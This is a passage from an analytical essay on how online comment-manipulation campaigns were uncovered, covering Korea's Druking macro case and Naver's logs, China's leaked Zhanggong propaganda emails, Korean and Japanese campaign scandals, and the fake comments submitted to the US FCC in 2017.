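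To reach 917 clicks from one account in two days, a person awake for 16 hours each day would have had to vote on a comment about every two minutes without a break. One person might do that, but it is hard to believe that 2,290 people did so in the same two days. Outsiders could not make this calculation from vote totals. The accounts' own comments would not have helped much either, since the manipulators wrote none on the January 2018 article that Lee and colleagues studied.

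The criminal charge, computer-related obstruction of business, also depended on this kind of record. The crime consists of disrupting data processing, for example by entering false information, and so obstructing someone's business. In a separate case in April 2021, the Supreme Court ruled that the disruption must actually have happened, but that a risk to the business is enough, even if no harm follows. The judge who fined the seven members in 2023 found that the false clicks had disrupted the comment ranking, because they had entered the statistics that Naver used to sort comments.

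On this reasoning, the victim is Naver. Prosecutors had to show that the program had run, but not that any comment was untrue or that any voter had changed their mind. In the separate April 2021 case, involving people who sold programs, one charge failed because there was no record of the buyers using them.

### Files, a USB drive and one evening in Paju

Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deadlocked on Druking* reported that a USB drive found at Druking's home contained proof of the group's activities, which went back to October 2016 and covered more than 90,000 articles. The material included rumours and comments slandering Ban Ki-moon, the former UN secretary-general and then a possible rival to Moon.

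In June 2018 a special prosecutor, Huh Ik-bum, took over the case with 87 investigators and 60 days to investigate. The group had encrypted many of its files with TrueCrypt, a disk-encryption program. Huh's team opened some of them by trying passphrases built from words the group liked, such as the name of a Chinese system of astrology and the society's initials. Press reports said that Druking's associates became more cooperative after that. If so, opening the files gave investigators their contents and also made it pointless for witnesses to keep quiet.

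A court refused to let Huh arrest the governor. On 24 August Huh indicted ten people, including Druking and the governor, and the investigation ended three days later. Huh was the first special prosecutor to choose to end an investigation before the maximum period was up. An editorial in The Korea Times, *Failed probe* (2018), complained that the investigation had closed without definitive findings.

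The trial court sentenced Druking to three and a half years for the comment manipulation and related charges, and the appeals court reduced this to three. The Supreme Court upheld the three-year sentence in February 2020, along with a suspended six-month sentence for illegal political donations, as Kim Hyung-min reported in *'Comment Manipulation' by Druking Kim Dong-won Sentenced to 3 Years*. The judges said they were not ruling on whether the governor had colluded with him, because nobody had appealed on that point.

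The case against the governor depended largely on what happened on the evening of 9 November 2016. Prosecutors said that he visited the Paju office, that Druking showed him a prototype of King Crab on a phone, and that he nodded. The governor said he had never seen a demonstration and had not known the program existed. If he was telling the truth, it would be hard to argue that Druking had acted with his approval.

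Oh and Jo report in *Core Pro-Moon Figure Kim Kyung-soo Guilty Confirmed... Cold Shower for Ruling Party* that both the trial court and the appeals court relied on the match between Druking's account of the demonstration and Naver's log records. Unlike the NIS files, which were one person's notes, the logs were recorded automatically, and Druking could not change them afterwards.

But the entries only record what accounts did on Naver. They can show that a program was clicking at a certain time, and other evidence can place a visitor in the building, but the entries can't show that the visitor was looking at the phone. Presumably a developer testing the prototype that evening would have left the same ones. The defence based its case on this gap. The governor's lawyer argued that nothing in the logs or in the group's reports from November 2016 showed a demonstration for his client, that the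 prosecutors had failed to establish the governor's movements, and that Druking and others had changed their stories.

The appeals court therefore asked witnesses about dinner that evening. Asia Economy's *No Memory of Dakgalbi on the Day of the Demonstration* describes a hearing at which the judges questioned Druking's brother, another member and the owner of a restaurant that served dakgalbi, a spicy chicken dish. One judge asked whether the members had waited for the governor before eating. If he had dined with them, less time would have been left for a demonstration. One witness did not remember whether they had waited, and another could not recall anything on the menu. Such gaps are unsurprising after four years, and they show why a server's record of the same evening was so valuable.

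### Did the governor's conviction rest on Druking's word?

The governor's supporters thought the case against him depended on Druking's word. Chung Sye-kyun, a former prime minister, said that judging the governor guilty solely on Druking's claims violated the rules of evidence. The broadcaster who had helped to start the affair called Druking's testimony "practically everything". Druking also had a motive to lie. The governor's lawyer said that after a prosecutor rejected a deal Druking had proposed, Druking began to implicate the governor more seriously because he believed this would win his own acquittal. The governor asked whether anyone would conspire in a crime with people they had met only two or three times.

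Prosecutors replied to the appeals court that objective evidence proved the demonstration even if the judges set aside Druking's testimony. They also said the governor had checked how comments were trending and had sent Druking articles. Messages of that kind are relevant to whether the governor took part after the evening of the demonstration, which the logs cannot show.

The courts sided with the prosecutors at every stage. In January 2019 the trial court sentenced the governor to two years in prison for the comment manipulation and jailed him at once. He spent 77 days in detention before he was released on bail. On 6 November 2020 the appeals court again found that he had attended the demonstration and upheld the two-year sentence (The Korea Times, 2020). According to Oh and Cho, in *'Moon Bokshim' Kim Kyung-soo sentenced to 2 years in prison confirmed*, both courts considered his attendance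 proven beyond reasonable doubt.

On 21 July 2021 the Supreme Court made the sentence final. It agreed that the governor shared the intent to commit the crime and contributed enough to count as a perpetrator, although he had not clicked on anything himself. His lawyers had argued that the appeals court misunderstood how much digital evidence can prove and disregarded the presumption of innocence. The judges rejected these points in one paragraph, without discussing the logs. This is normal for a court that reviews legal errors and does not reweigh evidence, but it means the reasoning about the demonstration comes from the lower courts.

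The objection is right that only testimony can establish the nod. It is weaker against the rest of the story, because a grudge may explain why Druking accused the governor but not why entries made on Naver's servers two years before the accusation matched his account. How much that match proves depends on how likely it is that the program was running that evening for some other reason, a possibility two courts thought they could exclude.

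A second charge, over the offer of the consulate in Sendai, failed. The trial court had convicted the governor of breaking election law and given him a suspended ten-month sentence, but the appeals court acquitted him because no specific candidate existed when he made the offer. The Supreme Court held that an offer can be illegal even if the candidate is not yet known, and upheld the acquittal only because no evidence tied this offer to the 2018 local elections. Some press reports wrongly said that it had agreed with the appeals court's reasoning. The platform's click records could not show what the governor hoped to get in return for the offer.

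### Naver's defences and the film reviews of 2026

Naver has since made several changes, including a ranking based on the ratio of likes to dislikes, public comment histories and warnings about sudden surges of votes. King Crab might have evaded the last two. Comment histories don't expose accounts that only vote, and an extra 105 votes on one comment over two days may not trigger a surge warning. The most direct defense is to count votes per account, which Naver can do privately at any time.

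In autumn 2026 *The Assassin(s)*, a thriller inspired by the fatal shooting of South Korea's first lady Yuk Young-soo in 1974, tested these defences. Critics accused the film of distorting history, which its makers denied, and angry users gave it low ratings on Naver. On 28 September Shin Jin-a reported in Financial News (2026) that the film had an audience score of 92% at the cinema chain CGV but averaged 2.4 points from Naver's general users. Seoul Shinmun, reporting on the one-star reviews (2026), described a similar gap on Naver itself between ratings from people who had seen the film and ratings from those who might not have.

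That gap does not prove that anyone used a macro, because people who buy a ticket mostly expect to like the film, and people who boycott it can still rate it.

On the evening of 29 September, the top review, which gave the film one star and called it a waste of money, had more than 1.37 million likes. By the next morning it had about 50,000, according to Yoon Ji-yu's Channel A report on the review (2026). If the corrected figure is right, about 96% of the likes displayed that evening were false. Naver said that one account can normally vote only once on a review, but that an error had caused votes to count more than once, on other films too. It said it had not ruled out hacking or a malicious program.

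While tracing the error, Naver found abnormal traffic that the error did not explain. Ahn Hee-jung reported in ZDNet Korea (2026) that the company had identified what it called mechanical abuse, meaning macros or similar automation, on reviews of *The Assassin(s)*. Naver went to the police on 1 October and announced this on 4 October. By then the dispute had spread beyond the website, and protesters were targeting one of the film's actors, as Moon Joon-hyun reported in *‘The Assassin(s)’ controversy deepens as Naver reports automated abuse, protesters target actor* (2026).

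Within days, Naver changed its explanation from a software error to an error plus automated abuse. Both statements may well be true, since investigations take time, but nobody outside the company could check either. It was also unclear how many of the remaining 50,000 likes came from real people. Luck also played a large part in the discovery. Naver might have had no reason to examine the traffic that week if a separate fault had not inflated one review's total to an absurd number. In 2018 a complaint from the ruling party gave Naver a reason to investigate.

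Naver then made votes matter less. It changed the default order of the film's reviews from most liked to newest, though users can still choose the old order. It also began to show only critics' scores in the rotating ratings display in search results, and it is considering a new way to sort reviews. Newest-first sorting slightly rewards posting often, which takes little effort if a language model does the writing.

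On 7 October Kim Kwang-hyun, Naver's chief data and content officer, answered questions in the National Assembly. Lawmaker Choi Min-hee, citing a study of Naver comments by the university KAIST, asked whether comments should be abolished and whether the company's measures against macros had worked. According to Jung's iNews24 report, Kim said that comments also have a positive role, and that Naver had detailed policies against faked likes and reviews but had found errors after a recent service redesign, and no measure was 100% perfect. This fairly describes the record since 2018, as Naver can recognise automated voting when it looks for it, but it has not stopped people from trying, and its own redesign weakened the rule of one vote per account.

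If a language model had written every comment in the Druking case, the clicks, the SIM cards, Naver's logs and the encrypted files would still have existed, because none of them depended on who wrote the text. The stray phrase that helped start public suspicion probably would not have appeared, leaving only the ruling party's anger over the hockey comments to raise it.

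## Campaigns exposed by leaks and insiders in China, South Korea and Japan

Uncovering the Druking case took police and Naver's logs, but other campaigns came to light because somebody published the contents of a mailbox, joined a comment team undercover or passed an email to a magazine. Although people wrote the comments, nobody discovered these campaigns by studying the wording.

### A Chinese district office's mailbox

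In December 2014 an anonymous blogger called Xiaolan published two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in the southern Chinese province of Jiangxi. Many senders reported comments they had posted for the government and pasted in the text to claim credit. Chinese internet users call such writers the "50c party", after a rumour that the state pays them half a yuan, about eight US cents, for each comment.

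Journalists quoted a few examples, but the archive was a jumble of screenshots, spreadsheets, Word files and links. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, combined hand coding with text-extraction software to extract the posts. They identified 2,341 emails, of which 1,208 contained posts, and extracted 43,757 posts. These are unusually good ground truth because the senders themselves had reported them as government work. King and colleagues don't know how the leak happened, but every name, phone number, email address and individual post they checked against outside sources matched.

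More than 200 government agencies wrote 99.3% of the posts. The propaganda office wrote about a fifth itself, and the rest came from bodies such as the tax bureau, the sports bureau, the district court and village offices. The researchers identified who wrote all but 281 posts. They found no sign that employees were paid per comment and guess that posting was part of their normal duties. They also looked for bots and found none, which fits the low level of automation that *Computational Propaganda in China* (Bolsover, 2017) reported on Weibo, China's main microblogging service.

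### Cheerleading instead of argument

Before the leak, people tried to recognise 50c posts by their tone. Most journalists and many academics thought the writers argued with critics of the government. King and colleagues collected 128 posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50c party, and in 65% of these the writer argued or taunted foreign countries. But the few accused people they could identify included a well-known economics professor, a comedian and a lawyer, none of them likely to be secret government commenters.

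The leaked posts looked quite different. One reads, in full, "I love China". The researchers sorted a random sample of 200 by hand and found no arguments or taunts. If even 5% of the leaked posts had been arguments or taunts, a sample of 200 would contain none about once in 30,000 tries (0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000035). They estimated that about 80% of the whole set was cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and thanks to revolutionary martyrs, and 14% was uncontroversial praise or suggestions.

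To test whether employees had reported only their most presentable work, King and colleagues downloaded 167,977 posts from the 498 Weibo accounts named in the emails, including posts no one had reported. The share of cheerleading fell to 51%, and the share of argument rose to only 6%. The employees therefore probably reported selectively, though some of the difference may come from private opinions they posted on the same accounts.

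The timing of the posts was more revealing than their wording. They came in bursts, and the largest, around the Qingming tomb-sweeping festival in April 2013, contained more than 18,000 posts, about two fifths of the archive. When riots broke out in Shanshan, Xinjiang, the Zhanggong office sent out an email at 5:30 p.m. that described the events as terrorism. By 8 p.m. it had reported to the city government that it had created hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development.

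King and colleagues conclude that the aim is to distract the public from events that could bring crowds onto the streets, though they acknowledge that this is an inference. Another possible explanation is that employees who must hand in posts choose the easiest kind, and a patriotic slogan takes less effort than a debate. The NIS agents copied and pasted for a similar reason. A burst of posts on a national holiday could also be routine, scheduled propaganda. The Shanshan posts are better evidence for distraction because the riots were not a scheduled event. *How China Has Adopted a Reactive Censorship Model for the Internet Age* (Rechtschaffen, 2019) uses the same emails and an interview with a 50c party member, and also treats the response to the riots as crisis management.

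### Searching beyond the archive

To find similar accounts elsewhere, King and colleagues needed a rule that ignored what the accounts wrote, since that was what they wanted to measure. They noticed that some employees posted from personal accounts, between pictures of their children and news about pop stars, while others used pseudonymous accounts for little except government posts. They called the pseudonymous accounts "exclusive" and found that two conditions were enough to pick them out:

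- the account has commented on or forwarded a post by the local government's Weibo account
- it has ten followers or fewer

In Zhanggong, 1,031 accounts met both conditions, and 829 of them did not appear in the leaked emails. The researchers then applied the rule to a random 100 of the 1,338 Chinese counties organised like Zhanggong. In those 100 counties, 64% of the posts were cheerleading, and argument and taunting made up about 4% each.

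The rule would also flag a pensioner who had recently joined Weibo and thanked the county for mending a road. The pensioner's posts would be cheerful too, so similar content cannot show whether the accounts belonged to the government.

So the researchers asked the account holders. With approval from their university's ethics board, they posed as ordinary citizens and sent private messages from pseudonymous accounts. Each message praised a comment and asked if its author had any "public opinion guidance management, or online commenting experience", which are the government's own neutral terms for the work. About 6.5% replied, nearly twice the usual rate for a good web survey.

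| Group that received the question | Answered yes |
|---|---|
| Accounts across China that the rule had flagged | 59% |
| Accounts named in the Zhanggong emails | 57% |
| Random Weibo users with more than ten followers who did not engage with government accounts | 19% |

The flagged users answered like known government commenters and very differently from the random users. King and colleagues infer from this that all the flagged users who replied were 50c party members.

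That claim is too strong, because the random users differ from the flagged accounts in exactly the two traits that the rule selects for. People who often comment on government pages could truthfully say they have online commenting experience without working for anyone, and the random group excludes them. A fairer control group would have been enthusiastic users of government pages who were known not to be state employees, though such a group would have been very hard to assemble. The researchers also withheld the number of replies to protect the respondents, so readers cannot calculate the margin of error.

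The accounts' creation dates are better evidence. At a meeting in February 2014, President Xi Jinping told officials to improve their guidance of online opinion. Government commenters in Zhanggong opened 156 accounts that month, compared with a monthly average of 7.7. Of the accounts flagged elsewhere, 174 were created two months after the meeting, compared with an average of 19 a month. The rule does not use creation dates, and thankful pensioners would have no reason to join Weibo at the same time.

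Other researchers have used the emails to test their own detectors. Miller (2016), in *Automated detection of Chinese Government astroturfers using network and social metadata*, analysed the metadata of 70 million comments on 19 Chinese news sites for traces of how government commenters work, and estimated that the government was behind about 15% of them. His models recognised posts in a leaked dataset with up to 94.1% accuracy. If that dataset contained only government posts, the figure measures how many of them the models caught, but not how many real readers they wrongly flagged, which also affects the 15% estimate.

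### How one district became 448 million posts

King and colleagues' best-known estimate is that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year. They reached this figure by scaling up in steps from Zhanggong district.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in Zhanggong in a year | 30,215 × 1,031 ÷ 202 | 154,216 |
| Posts per internet user in Zhanggong | 154,216 ÷ (468,461 × 0.62) | 0.531 |
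| Posts in Jiangxi province | 0.531 × 20.05 million users | 10.65 million |
| Posts per internet user in Jiangxi | 10.65 million ÷ 14.68 million users | 0.7255 |
| Posts in China | 0.7255 × 617.58 million users | 448 million |

The archive contains 30,215 posts from a single year and 202 exclusive accounts. The rule found 1,031 exclusive accounts in the whole district, so the first step assumes that the archive holds about a fifth of all posts. This multiplier is based on little data, since only 689 of the 43,757 leaked posts came from exclusive accounts. It also assumes that every flagged account belonged to the government.

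The calculation later uses two different figures for the number of internet users in Jiangxi, multiplying by 20.05 million and then dividing by 14.68 million. Using the same figure for both would keep the rate at 0.531 posts per user and lower the national total by 27%, to about 328 million. If half of the 829 accounts outside the archive also belonged to ordinary users, the total would fall to about 196 million.

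The estimate could also be too low. King and colleagues mention anecdotal signs that the police bureaucracy and the Communist Youth League run their own operations, which an estimate based on one propaganda office would miss. Zhanggong may also be unusual in either direction, since it was part of an early Communist base area and takes pride in that history. A figure in the hundreds of millions is plausible, but the exact number is not reliable. The researchers did not calculate a margin of error and instead published each assumption so that others could change it.

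Their claim that the government writes one in every 178 posts on commercial sites also needs correcting. They divided about 80 billion posts by all 448 million fabricated ones, but they estimate that only 212 million of these went to commercial sites. Using that number, the share would be about one in 380.

An early draft of the study, which put the total at 488 million, made headlines around the world in May 2016, including Meyer's *Here's How the Chinese Government Really Manipulates Social Media* (2016). Global Times, a newspaper published by the Communist Party's People's Daily, responded with a Chinese-language editorial defending "public opinion guidance" as necessary. King and colleagues treat the editorial as a tacit confirmation because it disputed none of their conclusions, although it did imply that they had confused official commenters with unauthorised groups. The editorial can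 reasonably be read as an admission that the practice exists, but it provides little evidence about the total, which the newspaper had no particular reason to check.

The bursts and the sudden wave of new accounts would probably have looked much the same if a language model had written the slogans. But 200 agencies would not have needed to email in their comments to prove they had done the work, so the mailbox might not have filled up.

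### The Rhee Park School comment team

The Zhanggong emails came out after the posts had served their purpose. In South Korea, Newstapa sent a reporter to join a comment team while it was still active, and published its report on 30 May 2025, four days before the presidential election.

The team belonged to the Rhee Park School, a far-right history education group run by Son Hyo-sook and named after the former presidents Syngman Rhee and Park Chung-hee. Its name also appears in English as "Livac School" or "Re-Park School". According to Newstapa, the group recruited people to write comments in favour of the conservative candidate, Kim Moon-soo, and rewarded them with certificates for teaching in Neulbom, the state after-school programme for primary pupils. A volunteer could therefore have joined to get a job, with little interest in the candidate.

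Police searched the group's premises on 4 June, the day after the election. Hankook Ilbo's *From the National Intelligence Service and Druking to Livac School* (2025) reported that the group was also suspected of using comments to try to influence various elections about three years earlier. A reporter who joined in 2025 could not have witnessed that, so proving it would require older chats, devices or login records, or a longer-standing member willing to talk.

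The certificates led to a separate criminal case against Son's daughter, the head of an education federation, over advertising that presented private certificates as government-approved. In June 2026 a Seoul court found her guilty but withheld a fine of one million won, a form of leniency in Korean law, Yoon Jun-ho reported in Segye Ilbo (2026). Seoul National University of Education had already cancelled an agreement with the federation to help train instructors. The ruling did not settle whether the comments were illegal. Son meanwhile became head of a youth support association authorised by the city of Seoul, according to BizHanKook's *'Comment Manipulation Allegations' Re-Park School Expands into Youth Counseling*.

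Undercover reporting gives direct evidence of how a team recruits and instructs its members, which comments and vote totals cannot provide. But a reporter who has just joined sees the organisers and a few colleagues, and is unlikely to learn whether a party knows about the work or how many other teams exist.

The method also depends on the team needing recruits. If the organisers had used software to write and post the comments, they would have had no reason to hand out certificates, and the reporter would have had no team to join.

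### Shinjiro Koizumi's sample comments

In September 2025 Shinjiro Koizumi, Japan's agriculture minister, was running for the leadership of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). On 25 September the weekly magazine Shukan Bunshun reported that his campaign had emailed supporters asking them to post favourable comments on an online video. The email came from the office of Karen Makishima, a former digital minister who handled the campaign's publicity, and included sample comments such as "He is sure to be president of the LDP".

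Koizumi admitted the next day that a member of his team had made the request, and apologised (Jiji Press, *Koizumi Apologizes after Camp Member Found Urging Online Comments*, 2025). Seiji Maehara, a former co-leader of the opposition Japan Innovation Party, said a spokesperson's resignation was not enough and Koizumi should withdraw (Jiji Press, *Maehara Urges Koizumi to Exit LDP Leadership Race*, 2025). Koizumi stayed in the race and lost to Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister.

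An email followed by an admission establishes who made the request, without the disputes about hearsay and logs that took up years in the Korean trials. It doesn't show how many people complied. Searching the video for the sample comments could help, but a real fan would also write "He is sure to be president of the LDP," so even an exact match would prove little about any one commenter.

It is debatable whether the request was astroturfing. Campaigns have always asked supporters to put up posters, ring friends and write to newspapers, and the people who received this email presumably did want Koizumi to win. But sincere supporters can still hide that somebody organised them. A supporter who is asked to say online why they back him hardly deceives anyone by writing their own reasons, but pasting a sentence from the campaign office gives other viewers the impression that the enthusiasm and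 the words were the supporter's own idea.

The sample comments put the Koizumi campaign slightly on the wrong side of that line. The reports contain no sign of sockpuppets or payment, and the request would have been easy to defend if it had asked people to mention that they were supporters. This case is much milder than Druking's and closer to the targeted mobilisation of party supporters on Naver.

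A campaign with a language model could give each supporter a differently worded comment instead of sending out samples. But if real supporters had to post the comments, someone would still have to ask them, and any recipient could forward the request to a magazine.

### What each insider could prove

| | Zhanggong emails | Undercover reporter at the Rhee Park School | Koizumi campaign email |
|---|---|---|---|
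| Who gave the order | The district office gave instructions, but the emails do not show whether these started higher up | The organisers whom the reporter met; a party's role would need other evidence | Makishima's office, and Koizumi admitted that his team had done it |
| Who took part | More than 200 agencies, often with named employees | Members whom the reporter could observe | The people who received the request, but not which of them posted |
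| How large it was | Well documented for one district, estimated for China | Only the part visible from inside | Unknown |

The documents gave the best evidence about what they were written to record. Zhanggong's employees were reporting their output, so their emails are a good source for the number of posts. Makishima's office was making a request, so its email shows where the request came from but not what resulted.

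### Do smaller campaigns leak less?

Replacing the workers with software leaves fewer people who could expose a campaign. For illustration, suppose each insider has a 0.5% chance of leaking, independent of the others. With 200 insiders, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. With three, it is about 1.5%.

A dispute in Japan shows why real cases may not follow this arithmetic. Since spring 2026, the magazine Shukan Bunshun has alleged that the secretary of Takaichi, who beat Koizumi in the leadership race, commissioned AI-generated videos attacking her opponents in that race and in the February 2026 general election. The magazine's main source is Ken Matsui, the entrepreneur said to have made the videos. Takaichi denies the allegations.

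By Matsui's account, his campaign had almost no staff, whereas Zhanggong's needed more than 200 agencies. In an interview with the Kyodo news agency, which Global Times (2026) summarised, he said he had used his own software to make between 1,000 and 1,500 short videos about Koizumi and another candidate, Yoshimasa Hayashi, and had told the AI to avoid defamatory wording. He said he spread them through about 300 accounts and closed the accounts after the race. The magazine of the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan (FCCJ, 2026) repeats Bunshun's report that the equipment was 20 smartphones with three Gmail addresses each, linked to accounts on X, TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. One account per address on each service would make 240, roughly consistent with the 300 he gave.

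Matsui says he held his online planning meeting with the secretary on 25 September 2025, the same day Bunshun published its report on Koizumi's sample comments.

He has more than his word to support his claims. Bunshun published 67 emails and what it presented as a recording of the meeting, and Kyodo confirmed that the phone number he had used to contact the secretary belonged to the secretary. Takaichi had said that neither she nor her secretaries had any earlier relationship with him, according to News On Japan's *Controversy Erupts Over Prime Minister Takaichi's Alleged Smear Video*. But in a written statement to parliament on 22 July 2026, the secretary acknowledged a brief online meeting with him before the race. The secretary denied having asked for any smear videos and said he had found no record of the emails attributed to him, as Xinhua reported in *Japanese PM Takaichi submits statement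 over smear video scandal* (2026). Xinhua and Global Times are Chinese state media with little sympathy for Takaichi, but their reports include the denials.

As in the governor's case in Korea, both sides accept that a meeting took place but disagree about what was agreed. The evidence is weaker than in a large operation, where several people can confirm or contradict one another, because the account of how the videos came about depends mostly on one man. FCCJ reports that some people think he acted on his own initiative to gain publicity or favour. Outsiders would also find it hard to check his figures for videos and accounts now that the accounts are gone, although the platforms may still have records.

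The case suggests that automation replaces the workers more easily than the people at the top. Software can replace 200 employees who paste slogans, but a client still has to arrange the job with whoever runs the software. That person knows far more than a district tax official in Zhanggong did, and may be a contractor with no particular loyalty. Matsui told Kyodo that about 50 candidates from various parties had asked him for videos or similar material during the February election, and that he had helped about 20 of them.

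One case cannot show how often this happens, and it is a biased sample because only contractors who talk appear in magazines. AI-run campaigns will probably leak less often than those run from large offices. The leaks that do occur are more likely to come from someone who dealt directly with the client and to depend on whether people believe that person.

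## Fake public comments on US net neutrality rules, 2017

In 2017, outsiders could study millions of suspicious comments on US internet policy without a leak, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) published the comments it received. The FCC, which regulates telephone and internet services, wanted to repeal the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking, slowing or favouring particular websites. It had to ask for public comment first. Between April and October it received about 22 million comments, a record, and in December its commissioners voted 3–2 for repeal.

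In May 2021 Letitia James, New York's attorney general, announced that about 18 million of the comments were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). They carried the names of people who had never agreed to them or who did not exist. Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021) describes the two largest sources. The broadband industry funded a campaign in which lead generators, marketing firms that collect possible customers' contact details, supplied comments supporting repeal, and a college student submitted millions opposing repeal.

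| Origin | Comments |
|---|---|
| Industry-funded campaign for repeal | about 8.5 million |
| One student, against repeal | about 7.7 million |
| Other fake comments | about 1.8 million |
| The rest | about 4 million |

It isn't obvious why anyone would pay for large numbers of comments, because the law requires an agency to consider the relevant arguments it receives but not how many people made them (Marcum and Paine, 2026, *How Many Comments is a Lot?*). Totals do attract press coverage, however. In 2026 reporters cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants as a sign of public interest. The true number was about 164,000, and a flaw in the government's comment website had inflated the count, according to *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026).

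### One letter in a million versions

The total also seemed implausible to the data scientist Jeff Kao, because it implied that about one American in 15 had written to the FCC, according to ABA Journal's *What is the FCC going to do about millions of bot comments*. Kao told Inverse that he worked alone for two weeks, outside class. He used software to group the comments by similarity and found more than 17 million duplicates or close parallels, Fortune (2017) reported. In one group of at least 1.3 million comments for repeal, the comments were not identical, as they would be in an ordinary form letter, because somebody had assembled each sentence from interchangeable phrases.

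An invented sentence about bus fares shows how this works. Each comment takes one phrase from every row:

| Slot | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I urge | I ask | I call on |
| 2 | the council | the city | our councillors |
| 3 | to scrap | to cancel | to drop |
| 4 | the planned | the proposed | the latest |
| 5 | fare rise, | fare increase, | price rise, |
| 6 | which hurts | which punishes | which harms |
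| 7 | people | residents | families |
| 8 | who rely on buses | who travel by bus | who need the bus |

One comment reads "I urge the council to scrap the planned fare rise, which hurts people who rely on buses." Another reads "I call on our councillors to drop the latest price rise, which harms families who need the bus." They share little except "rise" and some small words, so a reader might think two people wrote them. The table produces 3⁸ = 6,561 different sentences. Weiss, in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, gives the same number for a real sentence from the FCC comments, also with eight slots and three options for each. Thirteen slots would be enough for 1.3 million different comments (3¹³ ≈ 1.59 million).

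A search for exact copies finds nothing here, but a search for near-duplicates works. Each of the 6,561 possible sentences has 8 slots with three options each, so 16 other sentences differ from it in only one slot. If a batch contains 1,000 different sentences picked at random, about 93% of them will have at least one of these near-twins in the batch. A program that links similar comments will join most of the batch into one cluster, because the near-twins have near-twins of their own. Someone who lines up the comments in the cluster can then see that the same position always holds one of the same three phrases. Real people who adapt a letter, by contrast, tend to cut sentences, add their own stories and change the order.

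The method depends on having many comments to compare. In a random batch of 20 sentences, only about 5% would have a near-duplicate, so a reader could easily miss the shared template.

### Why a duplicate is not a fake

A shared template shows that the text had a single source, but the people named may still have agreed to send it. Kao stressed that many of the 17 million duplicates came from "legitimate public mailing campaigns" that gave real supporters a text to send. Weiss overlooked this when he attributed the overwhelming majority of the 22 million comments to bots.

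The figures from James's investigation allow a rough estimate of that shortcut's error rate. Kao found about 800,000 original comments, so treating everything else as fake would flag about 21.2 million. If all the original comments were genuine, the flagged ones included the 18 million fakes and 3.2 million genuine comments. Precision would then be 85% (18 ÷ 21.2), which is high only because fakes were so common. The method would also discard 3.2 million of the 4 million genuine comments, a false positive rate of 80%.

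The same problem affects Kao's best-known result, that more than 99% of the original comments favoured keeping the rules. That figure leaves out everyone who sent a form letter, and people who write their own comments to a regulator are probably not typical of the public.

Timing had similar limits as evidence. Comments for repeal were more likely to arrive in large blocks, according to Engadget's *Over 1.3 million anti-net neutrality FCC comments are likely fakes* (2017). That suggests a program submitted them, but an advocacy group that collects signatures for a month and submits them together would also produce a block.

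### Asking the people named

The most direct way to find out whether someone wrote a comment is to ask them. Some people had already found comments in their names and written to the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, to complain that their "identities were misused to express viewpoints we do not hold", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021). Such a complaint is strong evidence that one comment is fake, but it does not show how many others are.

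Two surveys in December 2017 asked supposed commenters whether they had submitted the comments filed under their names. Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said* (2017) reports that The Wall Street Journal contacted 2,757 of them, and 72% said they had not. Startup Policy Lab, a research group, drew a random sample of 450,000 commenters and quoted each person's comment to them. Among those who replied, 88% of the supposed supporters of repeal said they had not submitted it, compared with 4% of the supposed supporters of net neutrality.

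The 88% fits what James found later. The 4% cannot be right as an estimate of fake comments on the pro-net neutrality side. Even if all 4 million genuine comments had supported net neutrality, the student's 7.7 million would have made up about two thirds of that side's comments (7.7 ÷ 11.7). The most likely explanation is that the survey could reach people whose identities had been stolen but could not get replies from people who had been invented. A low rate of denials is therefore reassuring only if most of the people contacted reply.

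Critics of repeal and the FCC both mostly looked for fakes among their opponents' comments. In November 2017 an FCC spokesman told Inverse that the most suspicious activity came from supporters of net neutrality, and pointed to more than 7.5 million comments that used the same letter. Most of these probably came from the student. The spokesman had a point, but the FCC also refused to cooperate with fraud investigations, according to Engadget. Naver, by contrast, reported its suspicions to the police in 2018.

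### What the lead generators' records showed

A denial also doesn't prove that a lead generator faked the comment. These firms were supposed to attract people with gift cards and sweepstakes and then ask them to join the campaign, so a firm can reply that the person ticked a box on a prize page and forgot. Only the firm's own records can settle the matter, and outsiders cannot demand them.

James's office found that nearly every lead generator had made up the responses (Common Dreams, 2021). Firms copied names from old lists and claimed that these people had consented, and one firm used details from a data breach, according to Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*. The evidence included mock-ups of banner advertisements, which the firms had made before the campaign to show broadband advocacy groups how they would collect people's details (Wireless Estimator's *NY AG fines three companies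 $615K for faked net neutrality comments*).

Outsiders also could not see where the money came from. The campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 50 cents for each fake comment, and the money went through Broadband for America, a non-profit whose members include AT&T and Comcast. Three of the largest broadband companies provided most of the funding. The campaign's contractors also sent half a million fake letters to Congress.

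James did not find that the broadband companies had broken New York law, because her office had no evidence that they had "direct knowledge of fraud", but she criticised them in her report for ignoring warning signs. Because the companies had hired an intermediary, no study of the comments could have shown what they knew about the fraud.

The intermediaries paid the penalties. In 2021 three firms agreed to pay a total of $4.4 million. Fluent was responsible for about 4.8 million fake comments, React2Media for about 329,000 and Opt-Intelligence for more than 250,000 (Insurance Journal, 2023). Three more firms settled in 2023 for $615,000, with LCX and its principals paying $500,000, Ifficient $85,000 and Lead ID $30,000. The 2021 settlement alone slightly exceeded the cost of the whole campaign, which other firms had funded.

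### A language model joins a Medicaid consultation

Farrell and Schneier argued in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021) that the attack on the FCC came to light because it was relatively crude. Crudeness explains how the template sentences were noticed, but not the stolen names, whose owners would have been angry however well the comments were written. A 2019 experiment by Weiss had already separated the evidence in the wording from the evidence in the names.

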